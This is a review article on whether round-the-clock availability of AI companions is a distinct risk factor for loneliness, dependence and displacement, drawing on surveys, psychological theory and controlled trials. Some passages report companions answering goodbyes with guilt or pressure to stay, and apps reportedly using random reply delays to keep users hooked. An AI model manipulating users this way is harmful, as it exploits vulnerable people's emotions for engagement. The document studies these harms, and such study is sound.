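# Constant Availability as a Risk Factor in AI Companionship

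## What constant availability is and what would make it a separate risk

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in a similar way. It covers apps marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when someone confides in them. How a system is marketed is a poor guide to how people use it. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who spent more than three hours a week with Replika or ChatGPT and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika for help with their writing, and some confided in ChatGPT.

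Estimates of how many American adults use AI for companionship run from 4% to 27%, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The 27% comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey of adult internet users that also counted anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Of that 27%, only 32% had discussed their feelings with AI, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. That works out to about 9% of adult internet users discussing their feelings with AI and 5% turning to it when lonely, which is close to Pew's result. Age makes a bigger difference than wording. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional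 support* puts emotional use at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over.

The figures for teenagers are less settled. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media, also found 12% for emotional or mental health support in a 2025 survey of teenagers. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives that figure and adds that 33% had used AI companions for some social purpose, including role-play and conversation practice. A broader question produced a higher figure in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), where 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had at some point discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, though only 13% did so weekly or more often. Outside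 the United States, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

### The four parts of constant availability

Constant availability means that a user can get access at any hour, replies are immediate, conversations have no limit on length or frequency, and the other side never has to leave. AI companions normally meet all four conditions, while people and human services meet one or two at most.

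Constant availability means, first, that a companion is equally easy to reach at any hour. A good friend may take a call at three in the morning in an emergency, but probably not three nights in a row. Therapists offer scheduled contact, at times both sides agree on beforehand. Helplines come much closer to the companion. Many are open day and night and offer on-demand contact, which the person in need can start whenever they want.

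A service that is always open may still be slow to answer. A helpline staffed all night can have a queue, friends reply when they see the message, and a therapist may reply the next working day. An AI companion always starts its answer within seconds, which removes the wait in which a user might calm down, try somebody else or go to sleep. That wait has little benefit for a person in serious distress who has nobody else to try.

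Human support is also limited in amount. A therapy session commonly lasts under an hour, perhaps once a week. Helpline workers end calls so that others can get through, and some services set rules for frequent callers. Friends get tired or want to talk about their own week. An AI companion has none of these limits, and will respond as readily the fortieth time a user brings up the same quarrel as it did the first.

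The last part, the lack of a natural end, applies to both single sessions and whole relationships. In a human conversation the other person eventually has to leave, but with a companion the user has to be the one who stops. Over years, friends move away or die, and therapists generally work towards the client managing without them. Helpline callers may get a different worker each time, so often there is no relationship to end. When Knox and colleagues list "absence of natural endpoints" among their potentially harmful traits, they mean the relationship rather than the session. The two could easily have different effects, because a session with no end can keep the user up that night, while a relationship with no end may do no harm for a long time.

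Real products fall somewhat short of this definition, since servers fail, free plans limit messages and companies withdraw models that people are used to. Regulation or redesign can also remove one part of constant availability and leave another. For example, a service that closes at eleven at night is no longer available at all hours, but it still allows six unbroken hours of use before then.

### What usually comes with availability

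Companions also tend to be warm, agree with the user, remember earlier conversations and write like a person, and some send messages first. Any of these traits might produce attachment without constant availability. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times seemed to want to keep them talking. Both complaints are about how the system behaves during a conversation, so they could apply equally to a companion available for only one hour a day.

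Messages that the companion sends first are especially easy to confuse with availability. Availability means that the user can reach the companion at any time. A product could message the user at nine each morning and be unavailable for the rest of the day.

Users do seem to notice availability as a distinct quality. Manoli and colleagues divide the qualities that attracted their heavy users into humanlike ones, such as emotional resonance and personalised replies, and non-humanlike ones, including constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. But people rarely praise availability alone. One of Elon's respondents liked AI because "there's always somebody there that wants to talk", which describes both availability and warmth, so a researcher cannot tell from the remark which of them keeps the person coming back. Researchers who study overuse do not always treat availability as central.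 Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of teenagers' posts about Character.AI in which the researchers identified personalisation, memory and multimodality (the use of voice and images as well as text) as the features that distinguish companions from earlier technologies.

A more basic obstacle is that surveys and usage records nearly always measure how people use a companion rather than how available it is. Almost every companion on the market is available all the time, so someone who talks to one for five hours a day has had the same access as someone who opens it twice a month. Elon's respondents include someone for whom AI is "my best friend" and someone for whom it is a tool like a calculator, and the chatbots were equally available to both. Equal access cannot explain why one of them formed a bond and the other did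 not. Constant availability could still be raising the risk for everybody, but a survey of users could not show this.

### Three readings of "distinct risk factor"

The argument over AI companions is about what causes harm, whereas a risk factor in medicine sometimes only predicts illness without causing it. People who call constant availability a separate risk could mean any of three things.

On the direct reading, constant availability is harmful by itself. A chatbot that is always available and never has to end a conversation would make people sleep less and become less tolerant of waiting, even if it were bland and remembered little. If so, limiting the hours it is available should help users of a plain assistant about as much as users of a devoted virtual partner.

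On the multiplier reading, constant availability does no harm by itself but increases the effects of other features. Flattery that is probably harmless for ten minutes a week may be harmful when it is available at every low moment. Search engines offer some informal support, because they also answer instantly, at any hour and without limit, yet hardly anyone is emotionally distressed to be without one. If this reading is right, limiting a companion's hours should matter a good deal when the companion is warm and agreeable, and hardly at all when it is dull.

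According to the enabling reading, availability only permits heavy use by people who are already in difficulty. Restricting access would then reduce their hours of chat but leave them no better off, since they would find another outlet. An obvious one is scrolling through online content, which six in ten of the young people in the Gallup survey said they often or always do when lonely. Restricting access might even leave some people worse off. One Elon respondent described living "a very isolated life" because of poor health and relying on AI for social needs. For someone in that position, losing access to a companion may mean having no conversation at all.

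More than one of these could be true at once. Lost sleep is plausibly a direct effect of constant availability, while emotional dependence is plausibly an effect that it multiplies.

### The comparison that would tell them apart

Giving people the same companion with different access would separate the three readings. Researchers would keep the model, persona, memory and tone the same for everyone, and randomly assign some participants to have access at any hour and others to have none overnight. Other versions would each restrict a different part of availability, by delaying replies, capping minutes of use or having the companion end each session after a while. Randomly assigning a warm or plain manner as well would create four groups and distinguish the direct reading from the multiplier reading. To test the enabling reading, researchers would have to record beforehand who was lonely or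 unwell, then find out what people did when the companion was unavailable.

Knox and colleagues come close to this in their definition of harm. They count a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed version. Trials that compare a companion with no companion address the first possibility, but they add or remove warmth, memory and availability together. An otherwise identical companion with shorter hours is an example of a more responsibly designed version.

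No published chatbot trial appears to have varied the hours of access while holding the companion fixed, and such a trial would be hard to run. In the Elon survey, 47% of companion users regularly used two or more chatbots, so people may switch to another when one is unavailable, leaving their total access much the same. A companion with memory is also hard to hold fixed, because it stores more information about a person who talks to it nightly. The difference in access will itself make two initially identical systems differ within weeks.

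### Outcomes and how researchers measure them

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer contact with others than one wants. People can be lonely while living with others or content while alone, so researchers measure loneliness by asking about it rather than by counting contacts. They use either a single question about how often a person feels lonely or a longer questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 items and a widely used three-item short form.

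Emotional dependence means needing the companion to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is out of reach. Surveys tend to approach it by asking people to imagine losing access. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of Elon's companion users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Missing something is weak evidence of dependence, however, since people also miss friends they do not depend on in any worrying way. Common Sense Media asked children how hard a month without AI would be, and 42% of daily users said very or somewhat hard. That question covered every kind of AI, including homework help, so the answers do not measure emotional need.

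Problematic use is use that the person struggles to control and that harms sleep, work, study or relationships. A high number of hours does not establish it. Researchers usually borrow criteria from behavioural addiction, as the Drexel team did with 318 Reddit posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds about their overreliance on Character.AI. They looked for six signs:

- conflict between wanting to go on and feeling bad about it
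- salience, here a deepening attachment to the chatbot in place of people
- withdrawal, such as sadness or anxiety away from it
- tolerance, a need for more and more use
- relapse after trying to stop
- mood modification, or turning to the chatbot to relieve stress or loneliness

All six appeared in the posts. The team selected posts that were already about overreliance, so the study describes what the problem looks like but does not show how many users have it.

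Displacement occurs when time or requests for support that would otherwise have gone to people go to the companion. It is difficult to measure because it depends on what users would have done without the companion. Time diaries and before-and-after counts of social contact can help measure it, and questions about preference are a weaker substitute. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which gives the Elon survey's results question by question, includes items on how many close relationships a person has and whether they often go several days without much social interaction. The answers describe a person's social life at one moment but don't show how much of it the companion displaced. There may have been no displacement, since 39% of Elon's companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and some of those things would presumably have gone unsaid otherwise.

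Help-seeking means turning to friends, family, a helpline or a professional when in difficulty. Researchers either count the contacts people make or, more easily, ask people whom they would go to. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose the chatbot.

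How well any of these measures can establish cause depends on the study's design. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so a later difference between large enough groups can be attributed to the condition. A correlation shows only that two things occur together. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never, but it notes that either may lead to the other, or something else may lead to both. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes access for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to how they were doing, and researchers compare the two groups much as they would in a trial. A night-long outage at one companion service would qualify, although it would remove the companion itself as well as its constant availability.

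## What psychological theory predicts

Four strands of psychology make conflicting predictions about constant availability. Attachment theory suggests that a dependable companion could make people more independent. Learning theory predicts that people will quickly form a habit of using the companion, and might lose it quickly if the companion stopped answering. Research on anxiety raises the concern that instant comfort leaves people with too little practice at coping. A simpler argument about effort predicts that people will turn to whatever support is easiest to reach. Psychologists developed nearly all of these ideas by studying people and laboratory animals, so applying them to AI companions takes some guesswork.

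### Attachment and independence

Attachment theory, developed by the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, holds that people under threat look for somebody they trust to protect them, and that early experience with caregivers shapes what they later expect of others. According to *The relationship between attachment and mental health at work*, a review, an attachment figure provides a safe haven (comfort under stress) and a secure base (the confidence to explore). Both depend on the belief that the figure would help if needed. A child may play at the far end of a park for half an hour without going back to her father's bench because she is sure he is still there.

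By this logic, constant availability could even reduce use. Someone who knows that a companion will answer at any hour may find it easier to go to a party full of strangers without opening the app.

Brooke Feeney's *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) reports two studies of couples that support the general idea. Feeney asked partners about each other, observed them together in the laboratory, varied the help that one gave while the other worked on a task, and followed couples for six months to see how much they pursued their own goals. People whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed help were more self-sufficient. Apart from the laboratory task, this evidence is correlational, and it may be easier to accept the dependence of a partner who is already fairly self-sufficient. The partners also had lives of their own, and Feeney measured how they responded to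 distress, not how many hours a day they were available.

An AI companion plausibly makes a good safe haven. Whether it is also a secure base depends on whether it ever encourages the user to go elsewhere. Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Social support is a balancing act*, argue that partners ease attachment anxiety (the fear of rejection or abandonment) by supporting independence as well as dependence. Knox and colleagues suggest that a responsibly designed companion would tell users to enjoy their time with friends, and they cite evidence that popular companions often respond to a goodbye with guilt or pressure to stay. Attachment theory predicts nearly opposite results from these two kinds of companion, even if both are available round the clock.

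The theory may also fail for some of the people most drawn to AI companions. *Theoretical Boundary Conditions of Partner Buffering in Romantic Relationships* raises the possibility that some people want a partner to soothe them continually and don't want to develop their own skills. In *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals*, people with strongly dependent attitudes tended to feel worse after emotional support from a partner.

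A bond with an AI companion may not need constant availability. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it were converging with their perceptions of their own companions, so weekly scheduled contact was apparently enough for that. However, the participants brought strong expectations from companions they could use at any time, and people new to AI companions might have responded differently.

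### Rewards, delays and habits

Learning theory builds on the observation that people and animals repeat behavior that has good results. The result can be relief from something unpleasant, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Someone who feels wretched at midnight, opens a companion app and feels better within a minute is more likely to open it next time.

An AI companion always replies, so contacting it is close to continuous reinforcement, in which every attempt is rewarded. Phoning a friend is partial reinforcement, because the friend sometimes doesn't pick up. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, an article on behavioural teaching for autism, notes that people learn quickly when the reward comes every time, but the behaviour also fades quickly once the rewards stop. Behaviour that is rewarded irregularly lasts a good deal longer, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction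 effect. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives one explanation, that irregular rewards make it harder to notice when they have ended. Someone whose friend often misses calls won't read much into three missed calls in a row, but would take three unanswered messages to a companion as a clear sign that something had broken.

The effect concerns what happens after rewards stop, and with constant availability they rarely stop, so it is easy to misapply. Learning theory predicts steady use while the companion works. If the companion shut down, users should stop trying to reach it fairly soon, although attachment theory predicts that they would grieve. Both could happen, since people can stop opening an app that no longer works and still miss the companion.

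Hochman and Erev studied both stages in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013). They had 24 students choose repeatedly between two buttons, one of which always gave 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other button gave an average of 9 points, either as 9 every time or as 17 or 1 at random. Students chose it 92% of the time when its rewards were steady and 68% when they were irregular. For the next 100 choices it gave only 1 point, and students chose it 3% of the time if its rewards had been steady and 6% if they had been irregular. Irregular rewards slowed the fading, but students chose the button far more often overall when its rewards had been steady.

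A second experiment changed the value of the other button. When it gave only 2 points, irregular rewards drew more choices overall, 58% against 51%. Pressing buttons for points is very different from confiding in somebody, but the result suggests that an unreliable companion might put off people who have alternatives and keep those who don't.

Some critics think companies already exploit irregular rewards. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that companion apps add random delays before replying, and that this kind of inconsistent reward keeps people hooked. It doesn't name the apps, and learning theory only weakly supports the idea. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, attribute the extra persistence that irregular rewards produce to attempts that earn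 nothing, not to a lower rate of reward. A message that gets a late reply has still been rewarded. If anything, a delay should weaken the habit. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes how rewards have less effect the later they come, unless a cue that predicts the reward fills the delay. The moving dots that show a reply is coming might well be such a cue.

Delays would be more like irregular reward if users often gave up before the answer arrived. The content of the replies is a likelier source of irregular reward, since some are moving and many are bland, but that is separate from availability. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes the evidence on partial reinforcement as sparse even in gambling, where the idea is most familiar.

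Restricting access could itself create irregular rewards. If a companion were unavailable at unpredictable times, users would get used to failed attempts and might become more persistent. A fixed closing time should largely avoid this, since users would soon learn not to try after hours.

### Reassurance and tolerating distress

Attachment theory describes comfort as a foundation for coping, but clinicians who treat anxiety also see comfort that replaces coping. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, distinguish the two by the person's goal. People seek support to help them bear a feeling, and reassurance to become more certain that nothing bad will happen.

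The trouble with reassurance is clearest in obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts drive people to repeat rituals such as washing or checking. A man with OCD asks his wife whether he locked the door. She says that he did, and he feels better. But he has not learned that he would have been all right without an answer, so an hour later he asks again. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes the relief as temporary, and explains that reassurance helps maintain the symptoms because it keeps the person from seeing that the feared outcome does not happen. In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without performing the ritual, and tolerate the distress long enough to learn that their prediction was wrong.

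Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that such learning depends on "therapeutic friction", their term for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty in a patient's surroundings. How much friction remains depends on how quickly an answer comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how easy it is to get and how often the person can ask before the source declines. Constant availability makes answers fast, easy to get and endlessly repeatable. How well they settle the doubt and fit the fear depends on what the companion writes, so a cautious companion available all night might do less harm than a very reassuring one available only in the afternoon.

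Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a patient, called Hailey, with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT to interpret messages from romantic partners, to predict whether graduate schools would accept her and to check that her emails didn't sound aggressive. Armstrong argues that friends might have seen that this was making her worse, but ChatGPT kept answering. Hailey kept asking for predictions even though they increased her distress, and she lost confidence in her own judgement.

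She turned to ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup or a round of applications and could go days without it when life was calmer, though her access was presumably much the same throughout. This fits the multiplier reading of constant availability better than the direct one. As Armstrong acknowledges, a single case cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the decline in confidence.

Friction is not good in itself, either. Zaboski and colleagues accept that an environment where nobody ever answers would be no better, and that a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would interfere with learning in the same way as an AI system. Withholding reassurance can also provoke strong reactions in people with OCD, according to studies cited by Halldorsson and Salkovskis, who are interested in helping patients move from seeking reassurance to seeking support. An AI companion could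 in principle help with that in the middle of the night by keeping a user company through the doubt without settling it, much as some therapists coach patients by phone between sessions.

Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. They propose experiments that would vary the speed and certainty of answers while keeping the source the same, which would come close to isolating one part of constant availability. Their argument is strongest for OCD. It applies less to a lonely person who wants to talk on the evening after a funeral, because they are probably not missing useful practice.

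### The easiest support to reach

People in difficulty tend to use whatever help takes the least effort to reach, which could lead them to an AI companion whatever their relationship with it is like. Effort here includes money, waiting, embarrassment, the fear of being a nuisance and the chance that nobody will answer. Hwang and colleagues point out that companions cost little or nothing, and that users need not worry about annoying them. No study appears to have measured how much each of these factors matters to companion users. Ease can't be the only influence, since most children in Common Sense Media's survey would still go to a trusted adult first.

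If an AI companion takes little effort to reach, users will probably bring it some requests they would otherwise have taken to other people, which is displacement. They will probably also turn to it when they would otherwise have kept quiet or, as in social surrogacy, put on a favourite programme for company.

An invented example shows how differently the two affect a person's life. Suppose a woman has 20 bad moments a month. A friend would answer in 12 of them, and nobody would in the other 8. She starts using a companion that always answers. It covers all 8 of the unanswered moments and takes a share, *s*, of the 12 that friends would have answered. Her contacts with friends fall to 12(1 − *s*) and the companion handles 8 + 12*s*, so the total is 20 whatever the value of *s*.

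| Situation | Talks with friends | Talks with the companion | Moments with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| *s* = 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| *s* = 0.25 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| *s* = 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| *s* = 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The companion adds support only at moments when no friend would answer. At other moments, it can only replace a talk with a friend. If the 8 moments without an available friend fall at night and the other 12 fall during the day, a companion available only at night provides all the added support without replacing any talks with friends. Making it available during the day as well would add no supported moments and would replace 12*s* of her talks with friends.

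Real months don't divide so neatly between day and night. Of the 8 moments when her friends are unavailable, 2 might come in the afternoon, while they are at work. Of the 12 when a friend is available, 2 might come at night, when a close friend would still pick up. With *s* at 0.5, a night-only companion would leave her with 11 talks with friends instead of the 6 she would have with access at all hours, and 18 supported moments instead of 20.

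Whether that is a good exchange depends on things the example leaves out. It treats a talk with a companion as equal to a talk with a friend, and ignores that the friend might have wanted to talk too. It also leaves out sleep. A night-only companion is available when she ought to be asleep, so the schedule that best protects her friendships may be the worst one for her rest. For someone with no friends to call, the companion would displace nothing, so all 20 moments would be gains and closing it by day would lose some of them.

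The numbers would not stay fixed either, and different theories predict different changes. If the companion acts as a secure base, the woman should grow more confident, have fewer bad moments and perhaps call her friends more readily. If instant comfort deprives her of practice, the 20 could rise. Learning theory predicts that *s* will rise, because the companion rewards her every time and friends do not. The 12 might also fall if friends who hear from her less often stop answering. But such spirals don't always happen. Zaboski and colleagues recall that early internet researchers found signs of online contact replacing human company, and that the same group later found the effects had largely gone.

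### Relationships that never end

One month is too short to show what worries Knox and colleagues about the absence of natural endpoints. They present their hypotheses as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to a trait of the companion, and from the trait to its harms. For this trait they propose five causes:

- companions are digital, so they do not age or die
- companies have a commercial reason to keep users for good
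- short design cycles give developers little chance to see how users fare late in a relationship
- designers give users what they want now, even where users would prefer on reflection not to want it
- no accepted norms exist for how such a relationship should end

Knox and colleagues expect harms to begin when users have difficulty getting closure. Users may feel unable to give up a commitment to the companion's supposed well-being, which reduces their autonomy. The researchers quote a Replika user who wanted to be sure that the chatbot could go on without them if they were ever unable to return. Over time, such commitments could cut users off from the physical world, weaken their human relationships and leave them less open to other people's influence. All of this would probably lower their well-being, and keeping up the commitment would take time and money.

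This kind of dependence comes from guilt and can develop without constant availability, though constant availability might make it worse because the user never has an excuse not to visit. Knox and colleagues similarly expect constant availability to strengthen the hold that needy, possessive companions have on users. They deliberately simplified their graph by leaving out feedback loops, including one that may matter a good deal, in which people with fewer human contacts turn to the companion more and then see even less of other people.

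Knox and colleagues mostly propose gentler endings. A companion could mature, gradually dropping the behaviour that encourages dependence. It could develop a preference for longer periods of downtime, or its story could reach a conclusion. One of their models is the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet that became popular in the 1990s. Children were distressed when a neglected pet died, but some well-kept pets grew up, found a partner and left. Of these proposals, only downtime directly changes when a user can reach the companion. Any of them might hurt users, and Knox and colleagues expect that some would object vehemently to a companion with a programmed death. They also doubt that the endings of human relationships, which often bring profound grief, are necessarily less harmful than a companion that stays for ever.

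Knox and colleagues call the links in the graph speculative and say they have not tested them. They also accept that a companion that never tires and always responds may give crucial support to people with depression or anxiety. Researchers could test the hypotheses by varying downtime in a trial and asking users a year later how guilty they felt about leaving the companion and how often they saw their friends.

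## Controlled experiments with chatbots

No published trial appears to have given an AI companion downtime, varied its hours or capped its use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest by blocking people's access to AI assistants altogether. Other trials have given people a chatbot and measured the effects, or kept access the same and changed how the chatbot behaves. These trials provide evidence about loneliness and attachment, but only indirect evidence about availability.

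### Blocking access

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, a design they took from experiments that restrict social media. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

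Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This is a small drop, which would take someone of average loneliness to a point where about 54% of people were lonelier. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt slightly better supported. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly at either point.

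Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or brainstorming with colleagues, when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Chatbot use had therefore displaced some human contact, but mostly for practical help. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In the 14-day group, 42% of comments described little or no difference in participants' social lives.

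Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant that is always available lets people avoid the social burden of asking somebody for help. Their trial can't separate the effect of constant availability from that of the assistant's usefulness, because blocking the assistant removed both. Questions about recipes and work also tend to come up in the daytime, so closing a chatbot overnight would probably do little to stop it from replacing requests to other people. The heaviest users gained no more from stopping than anyone else, which suggests that long hours of use weren't the main problem. People with older accounts did gain more.

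The sample probably left out the people most attached to AI, since participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. Participants also knew which group they were in. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the 14-day group, but an analysis that adjusted for this difference gave similar results.

### Adding a chatbot

Short conversations with a companion seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and others, describes an experiment that compared one session with a companion to doing nothing, watching online videos or talking to a person. Some participants believed the chatbot was human, which let the researchers isolate the effect of that belief. In the journal version (2026), only talking to another person relieved loneliness as much as the companion did. Further experiments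 suggested that feeling heard was an important reason for the relief.

The same researchers also had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. They claim relief only "at the time scales of a day and a week", as quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review. People can evidently get this benefit without constant availability, since they used the companion so briefly each day. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single structured session with a chatbot reduced distress about a breakup seven days later, compared with filling in questionnaires alone.

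Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested for longer-lasting relief from loneliness in a trial of 296 first-semester students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. For two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media, the researchers asked for at least one interaction a day and prompted Sam to "listen actively and show empathy".

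Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. That alone doesn't prove that the groups differ, but PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the peer group also ended up feeling less isolated than the journal group. The chatbot Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing.

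Sam could presumably answer at any hour, while a fellow student might be asleep, in a lecture or tired of texting. Sam was still less helpful, so its availability did not make up for whatever the peer provided. Li thinks this may be because students had no chance to give Sam support in return. However, students exchanged only eight to ten messages a day with either partner, so most made little use of Sam's availability. They were also surrounded by other students. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

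In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. But the trial was small. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them would reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the effect Zhao and colleagues found.

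People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano asked people to rate the chatbot's influence on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and measured the size of the effect as the distance from the neutral score of 4. A harmful rating of 2 and a helpful rating of 6 therefore count as equally large effects. The researchers could assign people to use Replika but not to see it as humanlike, so this part of their explanation is correlational.

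Participants had to use Replika for at least ten minutes, but it was available at any hour and they could talk to it for as long as they liked. At a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review. Three weeks of unlimited access was evidently not enough to make the average participant keep coming back. People who seek out a companion themselves may respond differently.

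### Assigned use and chosen use

The best-known evidence that heavy use is harmful comes from a four-week trial with 981 people by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of the conditions made a significant difference to loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

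Participants who used the chatbot more ended the month worse off, whatever their experimental condition. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned the engaging voice but let participants decide how long to talk.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 20 out of 100 participants have a bad month because, say, a relationship ends or they lose a job. Their loneliness rises by half a point on a four-point scale, as it would have without a chatbot, and they talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day. The other 80 have an ordinary month and talk to it for five minutes a day. The heavy users end the month half a point lonelier than the light users, though the chatbot has had no effect on anybody.

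Comparing the nine conditions is fair because random assignment spreads people who are having a bad month roughly evenly across them. Those people may not be spread evenly between heavy and light users, because participants chose how much to talk. The team adjusted for people's scores at the start, but this can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week. The correlation could also understate any harm if people who notice that the chatbot is making them feel worse use it less. OpenAI's analysis of its platform data has the same limitation, because those users also chose how much to talk.

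The lack of difference between conditions does not rule out an effect of having a chatbot within reach all month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect any effect that all nine conditions shared. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but for the same reason the trial cannot show whether the chatbot was responsible.

To find out what heavier use does, researchers have to influence how much people use chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered a trial in France with a planned sample of 10,000. They would instruct half the participants to have a personal conversation with AI every day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Comparing everyone in the two groups is fair even if many people ignore the instruction. The planned outcomes include meals eaten alone and meetings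 with friends or relatives, which measure displacement more directly than a loneliness score does. However, the instruction would change how often people talk to AI without changing its availability.

### Companions that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest evidence that a companion's manner can cause attachment. In this trial, the researchers adjusted an AI model's warmth by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They trained a steering vector, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship through humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user. They multiplied this vector by a number, λ, and added the result to the activations. Positive values of λ made the model warmer, and negative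 values made it colder and more formal.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ between −1 and +1. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or politics, with a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models (λ above zero) with those who had relationship-avoiding models (λ below zero).

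| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

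Relationship-seeking models were at first 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and sadness at the end of conversations had increased. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They saw it in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding model. When the relationship-seeking model also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, since the warmest put some people off. Memory made little difference.

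These effects appeared with conversations of five to ten minutes each weekday. People can therefore become sad at parting or want more AI company without constant availability, which fits the finding by Hwang and colleagues that weekly contact was enough for a bond to start forming. Constant availability may still make attachment stronger, as the multiplier reading predicts, but the trial can't show whether it does because everyone had the same schedule. The increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, which hints that access matters.

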